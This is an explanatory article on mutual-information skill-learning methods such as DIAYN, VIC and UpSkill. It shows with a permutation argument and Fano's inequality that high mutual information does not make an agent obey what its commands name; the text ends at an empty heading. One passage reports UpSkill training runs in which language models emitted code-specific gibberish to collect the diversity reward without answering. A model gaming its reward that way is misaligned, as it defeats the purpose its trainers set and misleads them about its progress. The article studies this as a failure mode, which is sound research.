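# Why mutual-information skill objectives do not guarantee that an agent does what its goal says

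## What does it mean for an agent to do what its goal says?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A programmer usually writes the reward for one particular task. Mutual information skill learning methods use no task reward. They give the agent an arbitrary code at the start of each attempt and reward it when different codes lead to recognisably different behaviour. The best known of these methods is DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"), from 2018. Researchers often use the learned behaviours as the starting point for agents that take commands, such as going to a given place.

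Distinguishability means that someone watching the agent can work out which command it received. Semantic consistency means that each command produces the behaviour it names. The two need separate definitions because a policy can be fully distinguishable even when every command produces the wrong behaviour.

### A robot with four rooms and four commands

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. For example, a robot might move through a building with four rooms, A, B, C and D, which open onto one corridor. The state is the robot's position, and an action is a small movement. Each attempt,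 or episode, begins in the corridor and lasts long enough for the robot to end in one of the rooms. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Training changes only the policy.

A policy whose only input is the robot's position cannot send it to A on Monday and to C on Tuesday, except by chance. To make that possible, an engineer adds a second input, the commanded goal g, and the policy becomes π(a|s,g). The robot has four commands, each naming one room. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the reward compares the state the agent reaches with its goal. In Aubret and colleagues' example maze, any position can be the goal, and the reward depends on the straight-line distance to it. For the building, the simplest such reward is 1 if the robot ends in the room its command names and 0 otherwise.

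In mutual information skill learning, the extra input is a latent code z, such as a number from 1 to 4, which need not name anything. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw z from a fixed distribution at the start of an episode and hold it constant until the end. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) define a skill as the policy with z held fixed, so whatever the robot does under that code counts as a skill, useful or not.

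*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a skill as the association of a goal with a policy that reaches it. Under this definition, every skill reaches its goal. The definition of Hussonnois and colleagues leaves open whether a skill matches any goal, which makes it more convenient when that match is in doubt.

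### How much the room reveals about the command

The measure that these methods maximise comes from the theory of telephone and telegraph lines that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set out. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about something random. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. When all the options are equally likely, the sum reduces to the logarithm of their number. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, gives the case of 16 equally available messages, which comes to 4 bits. Four equally likely commands come to 2 bits, and an observer who cannot see the command would need two well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find it out.

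Now let the observer see the room S in which the robot ends. The conditional entropy H(G|S) is the uncertainty about the command G that remains, on average, after that look. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(G;S) = H(G) − H(G|S)

If each command always leads to its own room, an observer can tell the command from the room. No uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, the maximum for four commands. If the robot ignores its command and always drives to A, seeing the room gives no information about the command, and the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

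If the robot reaches the right room nine times in ten and otherwise ends up in one of the other three at random, the remaining uncertainty about the command is about 0.63 bits, and the mutual information is about 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. One error in ten removes almost a third of the information because any of the four commands could now have led to any room.

This calculation does not depend on what a command means. Shannon explicitly excluded meaning, writing that messages often refer to things in the world but that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", which is to recover the message the sender selected from a set. Weaver illustrates this with two messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". A free choice between them is one bit, as it would be between two strings of nonsense.

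A telegraph company could reasonably leave meaning out of its measure of information. In Shannon's scheme, the receiver ordinarily inverts the transmitter's operation, so someone has designed the two to match. A user commanding a robot has no such guarantee about its policy. The user relies on the ordinary meaning of "go to room B", and the formula for I(G;S) has no term for that meaning.

### What an observer can infer

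Distinguishability is a matter of degree, and it is complete when H(G|S) = 0, meaning that the command can be inferred with certainty from the room. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018), which introduced a method called DISCERN, describes it as a two-player cooperative game. The policy plays an imitator, which receives a goal state. A learned model plays a teacher, which receives only the final state and assigns a probability to each candidate goal. The players succeed when the teacher assigns high probability to the imitator's actual goal.

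The definition includes what the observer may look at. Some methods use the final state and others use the whole path, and two skills can reach the same final state by different paths. In the robot example, the observer sees only the final room.

*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) treats the commanded goal as a message that an observer decodes from the state the agent reaches, and compares two decoders. The identity decoder takes the state reached to be the goal, so if the robot is in room C, the decoded command is C. The Bayes-optimal decoder picks the most probable goal given the state, which requires statistics on what this particular policy does under each command. When the goals are states and the reward is for being in the goal state at a set time, the identity decoder's error rate equals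 the rate at which the agent misses its goals. The optimal decoder's error rate is never higher and may be lower.

Commands are distinguishable if an optimal decoder, such as someone who has studied the robot, can tell from its behavior which command it received. A user who says "room C" and expects to find the robot in room C has not studied it. This user relies on the identity decoder being right, meaning that the robot goes to the room named in the command.

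### The meaning map

To test whether an agent did what its goal says, we need to define what the goal means. The meaning map, m, assigns each goal g a set m(g) of behaviours that count as fulfilling it. This follows the idea of Colas and colleagues, who describe goals as constraints on one or several consecutive states. The constraint may be strict, as with a single target state, or loose, as with the instruction to "find a red object or a wooden one". In the building, m(A) contains all of the robot's possible final positions inside room A.

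A policy is semantically consistent, up to a tolerance δ, if for every g

P(behaviour in m(g) | command g) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.1, the robot that reaches the right room nine times in ten passes.

The words "for every g" matter because an average over commands can hide one that always fails. A robot that goes to the correct room on commands A, B and C, but goes to room A on command D, has an average success of 75 per cent. Its mutual information is 1.5 bits, more than the 1.37 bits of the robot that errs one time in ten on each command. Yet it never reaches room D when told to, so it does not pass at any tolerance below 1.

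The other condition is that whoever writes m does so without looking at the policy. Colas and colleagues formalise a goal as a compact representation paired with a function that measures progress towards it, and they say that both this function and the policy give the goal its meaning. The function describes how the world looks once the agent has achieved the goal, and the policy determines how the agent gets there. That is a reasonable account of meaning for an agent that invents its own goals, but only the function can serve as a test of obedience. If the policy could settle what "B" means, then "B" would mean wherever the robot goes on that command, and no robot could fail.

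Modirshanechi and colleagues also call a policy "consistent", but in a weaker sense. They require the agent to do at least as well at goal g when commanded g as when commanded any other goal. This compares commands with each other and sets no minimum rate of success, so it does not establish that a given command works. The robot that drives to A on command D meets the condition because it never reaches D under any command. A robot that ignores its commands also meets it, since ties count. The condition is meant to make the identity decoder as accurate as the optimal one, and for the robot that drives to A on command D, both decoders err a quarter of the time.

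Semantic consistency can also make commands distinguishable. If the sets m(g) do not overlap and every command succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, an observer who knows m can recover the command from the behaviour with an error rate of at most δ. This guarantee fails when the sets overlap. Suppose that B and D lie on the east side and someone adds the command "go to an east room". A robot that responds to both this command and "go to room B" by driving to B has obeyed both, but an observer who finds it in B cannot tell which command it had. An agent that always obeys may therefore score below the maximum on mutual information.

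### When a code acquires a meaning

If the robot is trained with latent codes instead of room names, and code 3 comes to lead to room B, we can't yet say whether that is correct, because nobody has said what code 3 is for. A latent code starts without an entry in any meaning map, so the requirement of semantic consistency does not apply until a person writes "room C" next to code 3 or software starts to translate users' requests into codes.

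Modirshanechi and colleagues write that translation as a separate function f, from goals to codes. The robot receives goal g, looks up f(g), and runs the skill with that code. Both f and the meaning map m start from goals, but f selects which code to run, while m defines what counts as success. If a user asks for room B and the robot ends in C, f may have picked the wrong code, or there may be no code that leads to B. Picking the best available code for each goal fixes only the first problem. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that this rule always yields a policy that is consistent in their sense, provided the choice can depend on the starting state. But if all four codes lead to room A, the commands for B, C and D still fail, even though the policy is consistent.

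*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "grounding" to mean making each skill correspond to the policy for a specific goal, and identifies this as the key challenge in connecting mutual information to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Skills can be linked to goals after training, through f, or a designer can build the link in. For example, Hussonnois and colleagues reserve part of the code for a category named by a human labeller, such as running, and reward the agent when its behaviour fits that category.

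The other option is to give the agent a goal that already has a meaning. The coordinates of a spot in room C identify a place before the robot ever moves, and so does the sentence "go to room C". For such a goal, m(g) is defined from the start, so the user can count failures from the first episode.

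## How does a mutual-information skill objective train an agent?

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) presents a method, VIC, intended to let an agent discover what it can bring about in its surroundings before anyone gives it a task. The agent has a set of options, each of which is a policy with a stopping rule and so ends in some final state. The policy takes the option's label as an extra input, which serves as a latent code. Training increases the mutual information between this code and the final state.

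Suppose an agent has three codes. The first always leads to one place, and the second and third both lead to another. Gregor and colleagues count two options here, because nobody could tell the second code from the third by its result. If the agent picks the first code half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, which corresponds to two distinguishable outcomes.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can be computed in two ways. The first starts from the uncertainty about the final state and requires the overall frequency of every state across all codes. The second starts from the uncertainty about the code and requires only the probability of each code given the final state. A model can learn to estimate that probability from examples, since the code used in each episode is recorded. VIC uses the second method and trains such a model, called the discriminator, q(z|s). The reward at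 the end of an episode is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing code z.

In their first test, Gregor and colleagues used a grid with 30 equally likely codes and a 20 per cent chance of a random push after each step. The agent learned to reach a different small area of the grid for each code. The method was much harder to run with neural networks. Training failed until they held the reward fixed while the policy learned, then held the policy fixed while the reward was learned. The method also discouraged exploration, because the discriminator had no experience of new places and usually guessed the wrong code there, which gave the agent a low reward.

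Gregor and colleagues therefore proposed a second algorithm, which drops the separate codes and treats the agent's action choices as the option. In a grid of four rooms, it reached 6.0 nats, or about 403 distinguishable end points. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that this algorithm's reward is biased when the environment is random, which leads training to suboptimal solutions.

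### DIAYN's objective

DIAYN applied the idea to simulated bodies with many joints. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, began with three requirements. The code should determine which states the agent visits. An observer should be able to recognise the code from states and not from actions, because some actions have no visible effect, such as gripping a cup harder without moving it. Finally, each skill should act as randomly as possible while remaining recognisable. With S for the state, A for the action and Z for the code, the objective is

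F = I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S)

I(S;Z) is the information that the state gives about the code. H[A|S] is the randomness of the actions in a given state when all the codes are pooled. I(A;Z|S) is the information that the action gives about the code to someone who already knows the state, and the minus sign means that training reduces it. By the definition of mutual information,

I(S;Z) = H[Z] − H[Z|S]

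I(A;Z|S) = H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z]

After substitution, H[A|S] appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

F = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z]

H[Z] is highest when all the codes are equally likely, so DIAYN draws them uniformly. H[Z|S] is subtracted from the objective, so its best value is zero, where the codes can be completely distinguished by state. H[A|S,Z] is the randomness of the actions within one skill.

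The last two terms can conflict, because random actions may take the agent into states that another code usually produces. A skill can be both random and recognisable only if the states it visits are far from those of other skills, and Eysenbach and colleagues included the randomness term to push the skills apart. They tested this term on a point moving in a box. With a small weight on randomness, the skills moved the point far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. A larger weight produced more varied coverage, and a still larger one made the skills hard to tell apart. Their main experiments used a weight of 0.1.

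### From the objective to a reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at each step, but F is a property of the whole policy. Two of F's three terms are easy to deal with. H[Z] is constant because the codes are always equally likely. DIAYN handles H[A|S,Z] with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that already favours random actions. The remaining term, −H[Z|S], is the average of log p(z|s), the log probability of the true code given the state.

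Calculating p(z|s) exactly would require knowing how often every code leads to every state, and those frequencies change whenever the policy does. DIAYN replaces it with the discriminator's estimate, q(z|s). For any one state, the replacement costs

Σ p(z|s) log p(z|s) − Σ p(z|s) log q(z|s)

with both sums running over the codes. This difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Averaging over the states that the agent visits gives

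I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, so on average an imperfect discriminator can only make the estimate of mutual information too low. If every state reveals the code completely but the discriminator gives the true code a probability of one half, the bound is 0.69 nats too low. Improving the discriminator brings the bound closer to the mutual information, and improving the policy can raise the mutual information.

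The expression inside the average becomes the reward for each step:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With four equally likely codes, p(z) is always 0.25, so the reward depends only on the probability the discriminator assigns to the code in use.

| Probability given to the true code | Reward in nats | Reward in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 99% | 1.38 | 1.99 |

The agent gets no reward in a state where the discriminator does no better than chance at identifying its code. The maximum reward is 1.39 nats, when the discriminator gives the true code a probability of 1, so there is almost nothing left to gain once that probability reaches 99 per cent. The reward has no lower limit. If the discriminator gives the true code a probability of 1 per cent, the reward is −3.22 nats.

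Eysenbach and colleagues keep the constant log p(z) term in the reward because log q(z|s) by itself is never positive. If an episode can end early, an agent that received only negative rewards would do best to end it at once. Subtracting log p(z) makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so the agent gains by continuing.

### One training cycle

The robot in the four-room building now has four latent codes instead of room names. One training cycle goes as follows.

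1. The software draws a code, say 3, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The robot moves. Its policy receives its position and the number 3, but early in training the code has almost no effect on what it does.
3. At each step the discriminator receives the robot's position, without the code, and assigns a probability to each of the four codes. The probability it gives to code 3 sets the reward for that step.
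4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that, under code 3, the robot reaches high-reward positions more often. The discriminator also trains on the positions from the episode, with 3 as the correct answer.

Suppose that, by accident, the robot has ended up in room B slightly more often under code 3 than under the others. The discriminator learns this and gives code 3 a probability of 30 per cent in room B. The robot then earns 0.18 nats per step there under code 3, so it goes there more often. Under the other codes, its average reward in B is negative, which pushes it towards other rooms. The discriminator's estimates become more certain, and the rewards grow. This is a cooperative game, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, much like the one between DISCERN's imitator and teacher. Code 3 leads to room B only because of an accident early in training.

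Every episode starts in the corridor, where the discriminator cannot do better than chance. The robot can still learn, because reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over an episode, and the robot can collect its reward later in a room. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with a hallway that opened into a large room. The skills overlapped in the hallway and separated in the room.

### Why DIAYN keeps the codes equally likely

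VIC can also learn p(z), the probability of drawing each code, by raising the probability of codes that lead to high reward. DIAYN keeps p(z) fixed, which Eysenbach and colleagues call the key difference between the two methods.

Suppose that halfway through training, code 1 leads to room A while codes 2, 3 and 4 all lead to room B. With equally likely codes, the mutual information is 0.81 bits. It rises to 1 bit if the software draws code 1 half of the time and each of the others one time in six. The second figure better measures what the robot can do at that moment, because there are two distinguishable outcomes. But the robot still needs practice with codes 2, 3 and 4 before they lead to different rooms, and those codes now share half of the episodes instead of three quarters, so rooms C and D may never get a code.

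Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, a term from sociology for advantages going to those who already have them. They measured it by the effective number of skills, which is the exponential of H[Z] in nats and equals 50 when 50 codes are equally likely. That number fell by about a factor of ten when they let p(z) adapt. The comparison used DIAYN with a learned p(z) as a stand-in for VIC, so it tests the choice of prior rather than all of VIC. Gregor and colleagues had already noted that p(z) can stay fixed, and they kept it fixed in their 30-code grid.

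DIAYN differs from VIC in two other ways. VIC applies its discriminator only to the final state, whereas DIAYN applies it to every state, so an episode of 1,000 steps gives 1,000 rewards instead of one. DIAYN also adds the randomness term to the objective. Eysenbach and colleagues credit the three changes together for the move from small grids to simulated robots.

### The skills that emerged in simulation

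Eysenbach and colleagues used DIAYN to train three standard simulated bodies. The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, the hopper has one leg, and the ant has four legs and can move in any direction across the ground. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, places DIAYN in the oldest line of work on skill discovery and lists its results as simulation only.

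The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. The hopper learned to balance, to hop in both directions and to dive. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but none of its skills made it walk in a straight line. Training used no names for these behaviours, and the researchers supplied words such as "running" and "flipping" when they described them.

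They also scored each skill on the usual benchmark task for its body, which rewards moving forward. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000, the lower end of the 1,000 to 3,000 that standard algorithms reach when they train on the task directly. However, a hopper can earn 1,000 by standing still for the whole episode. Other skills made the hopper fall over immediately and scored below 100. On the ant's task, an untrained policy that does nothing scores near 1,000, and no learned skill did better. The objective produced a wide range of behaviour, but whether that range included a good solution to a particular task depended on the body.

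### Varied answers from a language model

The same objective is still in use, including for problems unrelated to movement. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to large language models. When a program can check answers, often only one of several attempts needs to be correct. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Training a model on correctness tends to make its attempts alike, so further attempts add little.

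Variety helps because different approaches fail on different occasions. If two independent attempts each succeed half the time, both fail 25 per cent of the time. If one succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the average success rate is the same, but both fail only 9 per cent of the time.

UpSkill puts a short prefix before each question, made up of the word "Strategy" and a number from 1 to 5 drawn at random during training. The number serves as the latent code. The model earns one reward for a correct answer and a second for an answer that is specific to its code. For each token (a word or part of a word), the second reward is the log of the token's probability under the code in use, minus the log of its average probability under all five codes. This reward needs no separate discriminator because the model can calculate its own probabilities under every code.

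The sum over an answer is not strictly an estimate of mutual information, although Shah and colleagues describe it as one. Five codes can carry at most 1.61 nats, but the sum averaged 8.05 in one of their training runs. The average over codes gives all five equal weight at every token, even after the first few words have made the code obvious, so the reward counts the same distinction repeatedly. The reward still favours answers that are easy to tell apart.

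Shah and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark and tested them on 500 others. The table gives the best pass@5 for each model.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | Correctness and code reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5–7B | 86.0% | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1–8B | 90.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| R1-Distilled–Qwen2.5–Math–1.5B | 70.4% | 75.6% | 60.6% |

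Qwen's average over runs rose by 3.4 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone, and the share of problems on which the most common of the five answers was correct rose by 9.1 points. Llama improved by only 0.8 points over its best correctness-only run, and the third model got much worse. These figures exclude runs in which training broke down, often because the model produced a different kind of gibberish for each code, which earns a high code reward without answering any questions.

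In a smaller test, a model received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. Compared with ordinary training, the share of puzzles solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) rose from 0.793 to 0.897, but the success rate of a single attempt with a random code fell from 0.793 to 0.390. Different codes had specialised in different arithmetic operations, and one tried only division and remainders.

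The codes did not always correspond to different ways of solving a problem. In one Qwen model, some codes led to answers in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. In a Llama model, codes 2 and 5 gave similar step-by-step solutions, while code 1 often gave chaotic ones and was correct only 54.6 per cent of the time. Shah and colleagues prove that higher mutual information guarantees a larger gain in pass@k, but they assume that whenever a code changes the answers, it changes the success rate proportionately. This assumption can fail, because switching to Spanish can change nearly every word without changing the success rate.

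### A hundred skills for a four-legged robot

In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) used DIAYN's bound with 100 codes to train the Unitree A1, a robot with 12 motorised joints. They varied what the discriminator could observe. The reward rose fastest when a single discriminator received everything, including the position and speed of every joint. In most of the resulting skills, the robot stood still, holding a different pose for each code. Because the pose identified the code, the robot could gain little extra reward by walking.

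Their own design uses three discriminators. One receives the robot's linear and angular velocity, another its tilt relative to gravity, and the third its joint positions and speeds. The reward averages the three log probabilities, so a distinctive pose alone earns only part of the available reward. The robot also loses reward for collisions, high torque and jerky movement.

To measure variety, Cui and colleagues ran every skill for 20 seconds, divided the range of each measured quantity into 50 bins, and counted the share of bins that at least one skill had visited. Their design covered 58.7 per cent. Among the versions with a single discriminator, the best one, which observed velocity and tilt, covered 49.6 per cent, and the one that observed everything covered 22.2 per cent. The 18.3 per cent improvement they report is relative to the 49.6 per cent, a difference of 9.1 percentage points.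 The measure includes velocity and tilt but not joint positions, so differences in pose add little to the score. That choice is reasonable for people who want a robot to walk, but it comes from the researchers, not from the mutual information. They also ran the learned skills on a physical robot.

### Why variety needs no names

UpSkill uses each of its five codes once per question, and a checker accepts any correct answer. If codes 2 and 4 swapped behaviours, the same five answers would appear in a different order and pass@5 would not change. Swapping skills would not change Cui and colleagues' coverage measure either, because it pools all 100 skills. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) trains policies with several task-free rewards as models of fruit flies, and reports that DIAYN gives the best joint account of the behavioural and neural patterns it examines. Modelling a fly's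 behaviour also does not require naming each code.

DIAYN's skills can help with a particular task even if no one has named them. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest trying them all and keeping the one with the highest task reward, so the choice comes after the agent has shown what each skill does.

Cui and colleagues chose a finite list of codes partly to make the skills easier for people to access. But someone who wants the robot to turn left must first find out which of the 100 codes, if any, makes it do so.

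## How can the objective be at its maximum while every command is disobeyed?

Suppose an engineer labels the robot's four latent codes before training, with "room A" for code 1, "room B" for code 2, and so on, and then trains the robot with the mutual information objective. Each code is now a command with an entry in the meaning map, so the robot can obey or disobey it. The robot can earn the highest possible score and still drive to the wrong room on all four commands, because neither the objective nor the reward depends on the engineer's labels.

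### Relabelling the codes

The proof takes any robot, shuffles its codes and checks that the score stays the same. Let σ be a permutation, a rule that sends each code to a code and uses every code exactly once. For example, σ might send 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1. From a policy π and a discriminator q, build a new pair:

π′(a|s,z) = π(a|s,σ(z))

q′(z|s) = q(σ(z)|s)

Under code 1, the new robot does exactly what the old one did under code 2. The new discriminator gives code 1 the probability that the old one gave code 2.

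The mutual information, I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S), does not change. The new robot visits each state under code z as often as the old one did under σ(z). All codes are equally likely, so the overall frequency of each state is the same, and Bayes' rule gives p′(z|s) = p(σ(z)|s). In any state, the four probabilities are therefore the same numbers in a different order. Entropy does not depend on the order, so H(Z|S) stays the same, and H(Z) is 2 bits in both cases.

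The reward does not change either. In state s under code z, the new robot earns

log q′(z|s) − log p(z) = log q(σ(z)|s) − log ¼

which is what the old robot earned in that state under code σ(z). Training draws every code equally often, so the average reward is the same. DIAYN's randomness term also keeps its value, because it averages over the same four skills. For a method that learns p(z), such as VIC, the proof works if the permutation also applies to the probabilities of drawing the codes.

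Nothing here depends on the number of codes or on how well the robot has learned. The argument holds at every stage of training.

The same freedom appears in Eysenbach and colleagues' analysis of the best solution for a square grid with two codes. They prove that two skills that keep to opposite halves of the grid maximise the objective when its randomness term is left out. The proof uses only the facts that the state always reveals the code and that the codes are equally likely. A top-bottom split is therefore as good as a left-right split, and either code can be assigned to either half.

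The randomness term favours splits with a short border, because a robot near the border has to restrict its random moves to avoid crossing it. In an oblong grid, it therefore favours a border parallel to the short sides. The term can determine how the skills divide the grid, but not which code gets which half, because the border is the same length either way.

### Twenty-four perfect scores

To score 2 bits, the robot must end in a room that reveals its command with certainty, so each of the four commands must have one of the four rooms to itself. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rooms, and only one matches the engineer's list.

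| Commands obeyed | Number of assignments |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 9 |

The agent cannot obey exactly three of the four commands, because the only room left for the fourth would be the correct one. In nine of the assignments, the agent disobeys every command. Three of these swap the rooms in two pairs, and the other six shift all four rooms in a loop, as when command A leads to room B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

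Across all 24 assignments, the agent obeys an average of one command, since each of the four commands has a one in four chance of getting its own room. That average stays at one however many codes there are. With 100 codes and 100 named behaviours, an agent with a random assignment obeys 1 per cent of its commands on average, and under about 37 per cent of assignments it obeys none.

Training in effect assigns the codes to rooms at random. Software commonly passes the code to a neural network as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the code. If the starting weights for every position come from the same random distribution, the codes are interchangeable before training. The proof shows that the reward treats them alike throughout. Over many training runs that end with one room per code, all 24 assignments should therefore turn up equally often. This is true even if room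 A is much closer to the corridor than room D. The robot may find A first, but each of the four codes is equally likely to lead there.

Averaged over such runs, the robot obeys a quarter of its commands. A robot that ignores its command and always drives to A also obeys a quarter of them, and its mutual information is zero.

### Three obeyed commands can score less than none

A command-behaviour matrix shows both obedience and distinguishability. Each row is a command, each column is a behaviour, and each cell gives the percentage of episodes under that command that end in that behaviour. The diagonal cells, from top left to bottom right, show how often the agent obeys each command, and their average is the average success rate.

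Here is the matrix for a robot that obeys commands A, B and C but goes to room C on command D. We'll call it the sharing robot because two of its commands send it to the same room.

| Command | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The shifting robot always goes one room too far:

| Command | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D |
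|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the sharing robot's episodes end in room A or B, where an observer can tell which command was given. The other half end in room C, where the command may have been C or D, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits, and the mutual information is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. The shifting robot obeys no commands, but its final room always identifies the command, so it scores 2 bits, which is higher than the score of the sharing robot, which obeys three commands out of four.

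Relabelling the codes only reorders the rows of the matrix. This can change the diagonal, but it leaves the mutual information unchanged when the commands are equally likely.

That ranking does not mean training will turn the sharing robot into the shifting one. The sharing robot can reach 2 bits most directly by sending commands C and D to different rooms. If command D starts to lead to room D, the robot obeys all four commands. If command D still leads to room C and command C starts to lead to room D, the robot obeys only two. Either change raises the score by half a bit, so an engineer who watches only the score can't tell whether obedience has gone up or down.

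The discriminator's accuracy doesn't show whether the agent obeys commands either. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) uses this accuracy to measure "latent goal reaching" for methods with discrete codes. DIAYN scored 96 per cent on the half-cheetah with 10 codes and 92 per cent with 20. The goal here is the code itself, so reaching it means only that the discriminator can recognise the code. If someone applied the same shuffle to the 10 codes in both the policy and the discriminator, the score would still be 96 per cent.

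### What high mutual information does guarantee

The mutual information is zero if a robot ignores its command, so any positive value means the command has some effect on where the robot goes.

Mutual information also limits how obedient the robot can be. Suppose that each of n equally likely commands names a different room, and that a share e of all episodes end in the wrong one. An observer who sees the room can begin by asking whether it is the room the command named. The uncertainty about that answer is at most

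h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If the answer is no, the command was one of the other n − 1, which adds at most log₂(n − 1) bits. The observer has to ask this follow-up question only in a share e of episodes, so

H(G|S) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(n − 1)

This is Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s while teaching at MIT. Subtracting both sides from log₂ n gives a minimum for the mutual information:

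I(G;S) ≥ log₂ n − h(e) − e log₂(n − 1)

For four rooms, the minimum is as follows.

| Episodes that end in the wrong room | Minimum mutual information |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.90 bits |
| 10% | 1.37 bits |
| 25% | 0.79 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 75% | 0 bits |
| 100% | 0.42 bits |

The robot that errs in 10 per cent of episodes and spreads its errors evenly over the other three rooms scores 1.37 bits, the minimum for that error rate, because evenly spread errors give the least information about the command. The sharing robot errs in 25 per cent of episodes but scores well above the minimum of 0.79 bits for that rate, because all its errors lead to the same room.

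As the error rate approaches zero, the minimum mutual information approaches 2 bits. So when the commands name different behaviours, near-perfect obedience requires high mutual information. But high mutual information does not guarantee obedience, because the shifting robot has it and disobeys every command.

In the last row of the table, a robot that is wrong every time needs at least 0.42 bits, more than one that is wrong three times in four. To avoid the named room every time, the robot's behaviour has to depend on the command. A robot that ignores its commands will be in the right room a quarter of the time by luck.

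The inequality is most useful when the mutual information is low. If four equally likely commands carry only 1 bit, at least 19 per cent of episodes end in the wrong room, whichever room the engineer listed for each code. She can therefore conclude that some commands fail without checking any rooms against her list. However, the inequality applies to the true mutual information, and the discriminator's lower bound may be well below that.

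### Adding a reward that does not depend on the code

An engineer might hope that a second reward, for useful behavior, would also correct the labels. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, add such a reward by having simulated robots compete in games such as boxing and air hockey. A high-level policy picks one of five or six codes every ten steps, and a low-level policy turns the code into movement. The low-level policy earns rewards from both the game and a discriminator.

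Rho and colleagues regard mutual information as an "association mechanism", which attaches different behaviours to different codes. In their account, the game determines which behaviours are worth learning, and mutual information alone rewards any recognisable movement as much as a meaningful behaviour. They say it is better suited to determining which behaviour belongs to which code. The permutation argument shows that it does not fully determine this. Maximising mutual information requires punching and guarding to have different codes, but either could have code 3.

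The game reward doesn't determine which code produces which behavior either. If we shuffle the codes in the low-level policy and the discriminator, and shuffle the high-level policy's choices in the same way, the high-level policy picks the new code for a punch whenever it used to pick the old one. Every match then has the same course and result as before, so the reward is unchanged. UpSkill's reward for correct answers doesn't determine the assignment of codes either, for the same reason.

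A language model that has already learned from text may respond differently to the prefixes "Strategy 1" and "Strategy 2" before this training begins, so its codes need not start out interchangeable. This weakens the argument that every relabelling is equally likely, but it doesn't affect the proof, because the objective still gives every relabelling of the trained model the same score.

Rho and colleagues assigned the skills to keyboard buttons after training. Five people, two of whom had co-written the paper, used the buttons to steer robots through mazes and push a cube. After reading brief tips on the controls and practising for up to five minutes, they succeeded in at least 84 per cent of trials on each task. People can evidently work with arbitrary codes once they know what the codes do, which in this test they learned from the tips and practice.

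A reward that depends only on behaviour always leaves the codes interchangeable in this way. To break the symmetry, the reward has to depend on how well the behaviour matches the particular goal the agent received, as a reward for reaching a commanded position does.

### When the code is a direction or a position

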